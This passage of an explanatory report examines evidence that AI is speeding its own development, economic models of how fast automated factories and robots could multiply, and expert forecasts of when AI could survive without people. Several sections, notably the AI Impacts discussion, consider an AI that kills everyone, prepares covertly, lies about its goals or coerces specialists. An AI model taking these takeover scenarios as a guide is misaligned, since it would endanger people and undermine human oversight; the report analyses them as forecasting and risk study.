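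METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index combining the results of many tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on research that is harder to judge. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

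Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration had been lower than METR's. In its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the report on a later model, Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

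The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, though Infobae notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then without AI the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

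Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

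Even if the employees were right, a 12-fold gain on some tasks could produce only a twofold gain overall. Suppose that a project consists of steps that follow one another, and that AI does 55% of the original work 12 times as fast but leaves the remaining 45% unchanged. The project then takes about half as long as before:

0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would take 45% as long, so it could go at most 2.2 times as fast. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its program AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test code, had made one calculation used in training the company's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

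Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's staff saw the evidence, so their estimate deserves more weight than a company's unsupported claim, but both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret what they saw.

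A company's figures on its own progress can be too high or too low. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing so may benefit from appearing to advance quickly, but also from appearing cautious when it reports on its own risks. KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

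Such figures are more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies, because a constant bias affects every month equally. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, which could allow readers to follow it in this way. But if a newer model gives higher ratings than the last one did for similar records, the index will rise even if the work has not changed. Anthropic could test for this by having each new model re-rate some old records.

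### Whether the process can sustain itself

A year of faster progress does not show that the pace will keep increasing. Automation could double the speed of research once without raising it further, or progress could slow again as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen after AI systems had taken over all the research. The answer depends on how many times the quality of the software doubles for each doubling of research effort, a number often written as r. Suppose that software twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r stays constant and nothing else limits progress, then:

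time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took six months, the formula would give these times for five doublings, which would make the software 32 times as good:

| Value of r | Time for five doublings |
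|---|---|
| 0.4 | 49 years |
| 1 | 2 years and 6 months |
| 1.2 | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 1 year and 2 months |

The range therefore includes both rapid acceleration and near-stagnation. Davidson and colleagues think it about 50% likely that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and improving software does not give them more chips. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. It reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown considerably, so agents do not account for the whole increase. At Anthropic, METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in that conclusion because it had changed its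 mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Chips and robot bodies designed by AI

Better software does not replace a failed chip or a worn motor. AI has so far contributed to hardware mainly by helping to design it.

In 2021 engineers at Google reported in the journal *Nature* that a learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. They judged its layouts to be at least as good as those of human engineers, and Google used them in the chips that run its AI systems. Other researchers later found that older methods did at least as well in their tests. Google replied that these researchers had not trained the program properly beforehand. AlphaEvolve has since suggested a way to simplify one circuit in a later Google chip, which the company's engineers checked before accepting. In both cases AI did part of the design, and an existing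 industry made the chips.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months. A plant can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but making chips in large numbers takes many more months, and building a new plant takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip design later than software research, partly because hardware experiments must be done in the physical world. They expect chip production to be automated last, since robots would have to mine the materials and build and run the plants.

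In 2023 a group that included researchers from Northwestern University reported that its program had designed a walking robot in 26 seconds on a laptop. The program started with a simulated block that could not walk and repeatedly altered its shape until it could. It could not make the robot or test it outside the simulation, so the researchers printed a mould, filled it with silicone rubber and pumped air into the finished body to make it walk. Robots built from movable modules can change their own shape, but only by rearranging parts they already have.

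Software improvements can reach working robots faster than hardware improvements. A company can send a better walking program to every compatible robot overnight, but a better knee has to be built into new robots or fitted to old ones. If owners keep robots for 12 years, as the International Federation of Robotics assumes, and replace a twelfth of them each year, half will still have the old knee after six years. A new program might make up for some old hardware, for example by helping a robot balance on a weak knee, but it cannot add a missing touch sensor, and an old robot's computer may be too slow to run it.

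Because software updates spread quickly, a faulty one can stop the whole fleet on the same day, including any robots that would have repaired the others. A fault in a new knee affects only the robots that have one, and the maker can stop fitting it after the first few failures. Companies can reduce the risk from updates by updating a few robots first and keeping the old program on the rest, though this slows the rollout.

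## Economic calculations of how fast machines could multiply

People still staff the factories that make robots. Two economic studies estimate that if machines did all the work, the number of factories and robots could double about once a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Over twelve years, the stock would grow fourfold at that rate and 4,096-fold if it doubled every year.

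Both studies assume that machines could do all the work, so neither is evidence for the second premise. They estimate how soon machines would become numerous if that premise were true.

### What a factory makes in a year

Davidson and Hadshar's main method compares the value of factories with the value of what they make in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, the stock can double in a year. If it makes half as much, doubling takes two years:

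doubling time = value of factories and machines ÷ value they add in a year

For 2022 they give American manufacturing $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which is the value of its output minus what it bought from other industries. Both figures must be in trillions. Opportimes (2026), citing the US Commerce Department, gives value added of $2,650 billion for that year, and FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* gives $2,281 billion at 2017 prices. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts the buildings and equipment of the accommodation industry alone at $579 billion, so $5.4 billion is far too low for all of manufacturing. The error does not affect the ratio of capital to annual value added, which is 2.1 years.

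Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to a year or less by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. They note that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Damon Binder, who made the other estimate, is more cautious. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series, he cites data showing that a very good American plant gets about 50% more from its inputs than an average one, and he attributes only a third of that gap to things AI could improve. A gain of about 17% would shorten 2.1 years to 1.8.

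The ratio also includes everything factories make, though much of it is food, medicine and fuel, which can't become new factories. The mines and power stations that supply the factories would have to double as well, but the calculation leaves out their equipment.

### How soon a robot earns its cost

The other method in the research note imagines humanoid robots that can do any physical job under the direction of AI. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would run day and night (a factor of three) and match the best workers (a factor of two). At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months:

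$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years

Earning the price of a robot is easier than building one without an existing factory. The $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's owner spreads its cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robots and their factories had to double within a year, that charge would be ten times as high. Most factories also take one to two years to build, and building them faster costs more.

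For these reasons Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the five months to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that half the cost of making a robot goes to human planning and design that AI could do cheaply. They trust this method less than the factory comparison. The note's main text puts the doubling time at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

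The result depends heavily on how well the robots work. A robot as fast as UBTECH's, running day and night, would do about one worker's job and take almost two and a half years to earn $100,000, before electricity and repair costs. If millions of robots competed for manual work, pay for it would probably also fall, and each robot would take longer to earn back its cost.

### Von Neumann's model of a growing economy

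Counting in goods instead of money avoids some of these problems. Von Neumann did this in his model of a growing economy, published in English in 1945. He used it to work out how fast an economy can grow if it uses everything it makes to make more.

Suppose that an economy has only robots and steel. Making a robot uses up 0.3 robots (through wear) and 0.4 units of steel. Making a unit of steel uses up 0.1 robots and 0.3 units of steel. An economy with one robot and two units of steel can then make two robots and four units of steel in one period:

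robots used up: (2 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.1) = 1

steel used up: (2 × 0.4) + (4 × 0.3) = 2

In the next period it can make four robots and eight units of steel, and so on. Both stocks double each period because the economy holds them in the right proportion. No other proportion allows faster growth for long. In general, if A is the table of inputs, x the list of stocks and g the number by which every stock multiplies each period, the model looks for the proportions that satisfy:

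A × (g × x) = x

In the example, g is 2. An economy starting with one robot and only one unit of steel could not double both. It could use all its steel and half its robot to make one robot and two units of steel, then begin doubling. An economy with the wrong mixture of goods therefore grows more slowly at first.

Every input in the table is necessary, so if robots needed a chip that the economy could not make, growth would end here too once the stock of chips ran out.

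Machines usually last for many periods, so a realistic version has to separate materials from equipment:

output = materials used up + worn-out equipment replaced + (growth rate × equipment in place)

If an economy with $100 of equipment makes $150 of goods a year, uses up $80 of them as materials and spends $10 replacing worn equipment, it has $60 left for expansion. It can therefore grow by 60% a year, doubling in about 1.2 years if growth is continuous (0.693 ÷ 0.6).

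### What 402 industries buy from one another

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies this model to the United States. Every five years, the government asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The resulting tables for 2017, the latest complete set, cover 402 industries, and companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

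Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output about once a year. The present economy cannot grow that fast because extra factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The first part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the result depends on his assumptions. It uses 398 industries because the method requires each product to match the industry that makes it. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows above.

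| Assumption added | Factories keep their present hours | Factories run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost what Binder expects | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mines and oil wells need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment takes a month to enter service, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
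| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. He repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables. After he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data were unreliable, the doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany.

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing economy, robot-making accounts for only 1.4% of output, while construction accounts for 19.5% and machinery for 17.1%. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in his technical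 tables, such a rise would increase the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present factory hours.

Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. This is about twice his doubling time for day-and-night operation without construction delays, so the 20-month figure appears to leave those delays out. The last row of the table includes the delays and gives 2.2 years for a similar amount of consumption.

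The two studies are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his. Both rely on American government statistics. Their agreement on a year is therefore weaker evidence than the same answer from two unrelated teams.

### From six years to one

The six-year doubling does not refute either estimate. Robot makers today build what customers order, in factories that need human workers, so their growth is weak evidence of the fastest possible pace. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was high. But those industries were small enough to draw steel, chips and workers from a much larger economy, which an economy doubling as a whole could not do.

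Yearly doubling would not begin at once either. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change from today's economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too few machines for rapid growth. In his model, people's consumption stays at its present level. Electricity supply, which takes a lot of equipment to expand, doubles after about four years and again about two years later. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

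Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through sensors and advising them as they work. They estimate that better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce could together raise physical output about tenfold. During this stage AI would do the planning but people would still do the physical work, so machines would not yet be self-sufficient.

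No such boom had appeared in the statistics by mid-2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive growth and reports no decisive evidence that such growth has begun.

### Whether growth would speed up

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. From records of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became so much cheaper that their growth rate doubled. Suppose that this takes three doublings, and that the first three take a year each. The next three take half a year each, the three after that a quarter, and so on:

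3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

The formula gives an infinite number of robots within six years, so it must stop holding at some point. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a plausible maximum growth rate. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that complex machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is generous to machines, because a rat eats food that other organisms have made and does not have to produce steel or chips.

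Binder's faster estimate stays closer to known technology. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes the automated economy would use methods that suit cheap labour. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less equipment for each tonne of steel, so it could be the better design if robots did the work. Offices and driver's cabs would become unnecessary, and machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner. With these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

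Economists disagree about how far to trust such extrapolations. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant argues that growth models rely on simplifications that may fail far outside historical experience. Tamay Besiroglu replies that growth has accelerated before, since today's economies grow much faster than those of two centuries ago. Past accelerations show that the growth rate can change, but a yearly doubling would be faster than any whole economy has grown, and people in those economies still did the work that the calculations give to machines.

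### Work that machines cannot yet do

Binder's calculation starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI would soon lead to capable robots. To do every remote job, including engineering and animation, an AI would have to predict how objects move and control things in real time, and those skills would also let it operate machinery. He says adequate hardware has existed for decades. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks.

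These examples show that crude hands can do a lot when a person controls them, but not that such hands can do every job in 402 industries. People still assemble the hands of the robots built in Munich. Binder says that current AI is not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

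Binder largely concedes this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warns against high confidence. It defines explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. At 30% a year, output would double in about 2.6 years, so growth could meet this definition and still be much slower than Binder's.

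A few tasks that are hard to automate could limit the output of the whole economy. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. For example, if robots could make every part of a car except its brakes, the number of finished cars would depend on how many brakes people could make.

Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could take over those that still need people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. His reply works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for running a chip plant, which takes a long apprenticeship.

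A reader of the series objected that chip production might be too complex to double every year. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that building more chip plants could compensate for long waits. But he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail, and that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables.

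It matters for closure that the tables record how many dollars of electronics an industry buys but do not distinguish an ordinary chip from one that only a few plants can make. Binder also models a country without foreign trade, so he has to assume that American industries could make today's imports by their own average methods. He does not address how small a self-copying factory could be, because the replicator in his calculation is an entire national economy.

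### Time to build

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. Steel in an unfinished factory produces nothing, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, two years of waiting costs more than two doublings. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple formula for an economy with one kind of machine:

growth rate = output per machine × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If each machine could make 0.8 machines a year and new machines started producing immediately, the number of machines would double in about ten months. If each new machine started producing only after a year, the growth rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.49 a year and doubling would take 17 months. Making the machines twice as productive would then raise the growth rate by only about 54%, because the one-year delay would remain.

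Construction delays lengthen the doubling time in the full model, but it stays well under two years. Binder assumes that robot crews could finish factories in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the building time. Even if that average were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time in his model would be 1.5 years with factories running day and night.

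### Ore, fuel and heat

The supply of metals would slow growth very little at first. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lengthen the doubling time by about a week, because mining is a small part of the economy and iron, the metal it needs most, is plentiful. Copper is scarcer. Miners dug ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore containing about 0.5%. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times the present size would have to use ore containing about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the wires would need to be thicker.

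Binder's estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times as large, which is 3.3 doublings. They support a few years of yearly doubling, but a decade of it would make the economy 1,024 times as large.

Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain, and that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion. Increasing that stock fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

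Without fossil fuels, Binder expects doubling times nearer two years than one. His model gives 1.4 years for nuclear power and 1.5 years for solar panels with four hours of battery storage, if factories run day and night and construction delays are ignored. Both times are longer than the 1.0 years in the earlier table, although he intends that row to cover the switch away from fossil fuels. The solar figure is also optimistic, because Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable.

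Solar panels also limit growth because they take time to produce as much energy as went into making them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that today's silicon panels take about a year. Thin panels designed to last only a year might take days, and Binder calculates that a power system built from them could double within weeks. He thinks complex machinery, including chips, might then limit growth instead.

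*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that physical limits rule out explosive growth, because greater efficiency leads people to use more and so total energy use keeps rising. There is certainly a limit, but Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. Binder's robots draw about ten times as much power, which would reduce the number to 10 trillion.

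But the limit is far above present consumption. The world uses about 18 trillion watts, and 5% of the sunlight is about 10,000 trillion, roughly nine doublings more. If energy use doubled every year, growth would have to slow within a decade. The limit is a strong argument against rapid growth lasting long on Earth, but not against it starting.

### Demand and politics

Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people today make things because someone wants them. An automated economy could instead use most of its output to build more factories, and other readers suggested that an arms race might give governments a reason to do so. Owners would still have to choose expansion over consumption. In the last row of Binder's table, higher consumption roughly doubles the economy's doubling time.

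Governments could also forbid the expansion. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks that stopping it would be very hard, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production, which could also become military power. (He also warns that citizens could lose influence over states that no longer needed their work.)

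His argument assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If it needed chips or chip-making machines that only a few countries could supply, those countries could slow everyone else by refusing to sell. The more a country had to import to build its machines, the easier it would be for others to stop them from multiplying.

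## Expert forecasts of machines that can survive without people

The growth calculations start from an economy in which machines already do all the work, and a few forecasters have tried to estimate when, if ever, such an economy might exist. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, proposed counting AI systems as self-sufficient if they could survive the sudden death of every person on Earth. They would have to be able to keep running and making more copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that already existed.

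Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar test for AGI. According to Coinlive, an AI would pass his test if, once loaded into a robot body, it could carry on civilisation alone. In Cotra's test, the AI has only the equipment that people have already installed. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, an AI that knew how to do the work could fail for lack of robots. Cotra expects any such shortage to be brief, because companies would race to automate their own production. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

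To pass the test, the machines would have to repair and eventually replace the power lines, buildings and chips they run on. At first they could multiply by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also start with every factory and stockpile that people left behind, so passing would not show that a small seed of machines could do the same.

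### If people disappeared today

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone now would probably destroy itself too. People run the power stations and make the spare parts for them. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step in making advanced chips.

A commenter objected that AI Impacts had not looked at the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and had missed obvious partial remedies. For example, most demand for electricity would disappear without people, and robots could run some chips directly from solar panels. They could also salvage processors from a large existing stock. If processors fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, 1% of them will still work after about 28 years (6 × ln 100 ≈ 27.6). Machines that needed only that 1% would have that long to learn to make more. The period would be shorter if processors became more likely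 to fail with age, and longer if spares were kept switched off.

Salvage requires robots that can find, test and refit parts without help, and nobody has demonstrated robots that can do this across a whole power and computing system. The AI Impacts argument is therefore convincing for today's machines, but it includes no estimate of when it will stop being true.

AI Impacts also considers an AI that prepares in advance. People would notice it practising in chip plants and power stations much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or force skilled people to work for it while it learned, but it would need specialists in many countries to cooperate at once.

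### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

A 50% chance over ten years averages about 7% a year, and a 10% chance over twenty years averages about 0.5% a year, so the two forecasts' average annual chances differ more than tenfold. Cotra does not expect the chance to be the same every year, however. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she gave self-sufficiency only a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. In the main route she imagined, AI would take over AI research by mid-2026, soon surpass the best human experts in every field,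 and then work out how to run all the industry it needed with existing humanoid robots and other machinery. In August, Anthropic still rated none of its AI research as fully automated, so that route had fallen behind schedule.

Lee is cautious partly because one of his own predictions failed. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Although the company has grown a great deal since, its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that deliveries earned too little.

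### Minds, hands and repairs

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their control programs are not good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, whereas a robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up.

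Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the data to train a robot's sense of touch because they don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to make up for cameras being worse than eyes. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

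Engineers could partly separate the two explanations by having skilled people operate the robots remotely. If a person could do a job through the robot, its body would be good enough for that job and the missing part would be the control program. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the operator might have needed a sense of touch rather than a better robot hand.

The forecasts also depend on how many robots are needed. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with human abilities to the 100 million or one billion affordable robots that could replace people. Cotra thinks that millions of bodies could sustain a reasonably large AI population. If makers built 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over thirteen, and a billion after almost seventeen. This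 growth could therefore be fast enough for Cotra's forecast but too slow for Lee's.

Production of humanoid robots has already passed 10,000 a year. Counterpoint's estimate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026 implies about 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in less than eleven years. Lee accepts such extrapolation once a capable robot is in production, but he does not think today's robots are capable enough.

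He also points out that such totals ignore repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be uneconomic. The effect of breakdowns depends on who does the repairs and how long they take. If a robot ran for 168 hours between breakdowns and another robot could repair it in five hours, repairs would take about 3% of the robots' working time. If each repair took 200 hours, the robots could not keep up with the breakdowns. Even with quick repairs, a million such robots would wear out 52 million elbow motors a year.

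Many of Lee's points concern cost rather than physical possibility. A factory owner may find it cheaper to buy a simple robot that does 90% of a job and pay a person to put the box of parts beside it. Machines that could replace that person might then exist without anyone installing them. Because Cotra's test counts only installed machines, her forecast can come true only if the last jobs are worth automating.

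### Jobs in many places

Lee thinks the remaining human jobs would be hard to eliminate because they are scattered. People cut timber, climb poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect them. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there to do the other 1%.

The number of people needed could therefore stay high even if they had little to do. Suppose that 100,000 sites each need one person on call at all hours. With 40-hour weeks, that takes 4.2 people per site (168 ÷ 40), or 420,000 across all sites, even if each person intervenes for only a few minutes a day. Robots that could travel between sites or handle rare faults would reduce the number much more than robots that did the routine work slightly faster.

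Collier raised the related difficulty that companies have a strong reason to automate chip-making, but less reason to automate the many minor industries that supply it. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over most of those jobs at about the same time. She compared this to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because companies trained them on a wide range of text. Her comparison assumes that robots can get similarly broad training. Huge amounts of text already existed for language models, whereas robot makers have to collect much of their data by having robots or people do the work.

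### Unwritten know-how

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. The missing knowledge would include what individual workers in Taiwan know about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this know-how before anyone vanished, because automating such valuable work would be profitable. She adds that AI systems might become such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

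Lee questioned the financial incentive to replace a chip plant's staff. The owner would save their salaries, but the plant might not run any faster, and Lee assumes that most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. Collier noted that a shortage of trained workers has held back plants in the United States. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

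Trial and error would also take time, however quickly an AI thought. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a plant and a fault shows up only in the finished chip, the AI can make only four attempts a year one after another. It could test many settings at once on different wafers, but only while the plant had working machines and pure materials. Learning while people still run the plants is therefore much safer for the machines than learning afterwards, which supports Cotra's first reply more than her second.

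She also thinks very capable AI might get around the need for chip plants by directing laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find an alternative, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird, saying that engineers have built aeroplanes but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

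### Weaker milestones

Machines could depend on far fewer people long before they can survive without any. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which AI makes all the decisions, millions of robots do most of the work, and a thousand unskilled people do the remaining odd jobs, wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. He hopes people would refuse to take part.

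In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if people or machines stopped working:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines still produce something |
| Parity | Losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if people left |

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle without people. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the production of AI, including chips and power, would then follow mainly through installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to use. Almost all of Lee's objections are about how long that would take.

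Adequacy in production would not be enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose machines without people could make 500,000 processors a year, each lasting six years. They could keep about three million running (500,000 × 6). If they started with 60 million, the number running would eventually fall by 95%. The machine population would survive at that lower level if the machines could also maintain the chip plants, but it would pass Cotra's test only if output then began to grow.

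### Asking language models

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, approached the question by listing what machines would need. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT which technologies would let AI and robots last without human help. He combined its answers with his own knowledge to get 21 technologies in five groups:

- Hardware: self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing, spare parts, security, physical protection and self-replication
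- Resources: energy supply, energy efficiency and obtaining materials
- Perception: recognition and advanced sensing
- Learning: evolutionary computing, self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning and transfer learning
- Cooperation: communication technology, communication between AI systems, and three kinds of ethical ability

The list is a useful reminder that survival takes more than intelligence, but its items are not equally important. Chip plants, which are only part of the manufacturing item, could take longer to automate than everything under learning. Machines might not need evolutionary computing, since it is one method among several. They would also have little use for judging what is ethical in human society if no people were left.

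Yamakawa then had language models rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (might take more than a century). They rated each one separately for machines with full human help, machines with remote help, machines on Earth with no help, and machines in space with no help. In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as help decreased and were highest for space. Two of those four runs put many technologies a century or more away for machines on Earth with no help. The other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics.

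The fifth run used Google's Gemini in much the same way as the fourth but produced the reverse order, with space without people as the easiest setting and most technologies achievable there within a few decades. Yamakawa suggests reasons why this might be right, such as plentiful sunlight, a stable environment and fewer regulations. But a method that can give opposite answers to nearly the same question is unreliable, even if one of the answers has a plausible explanation.

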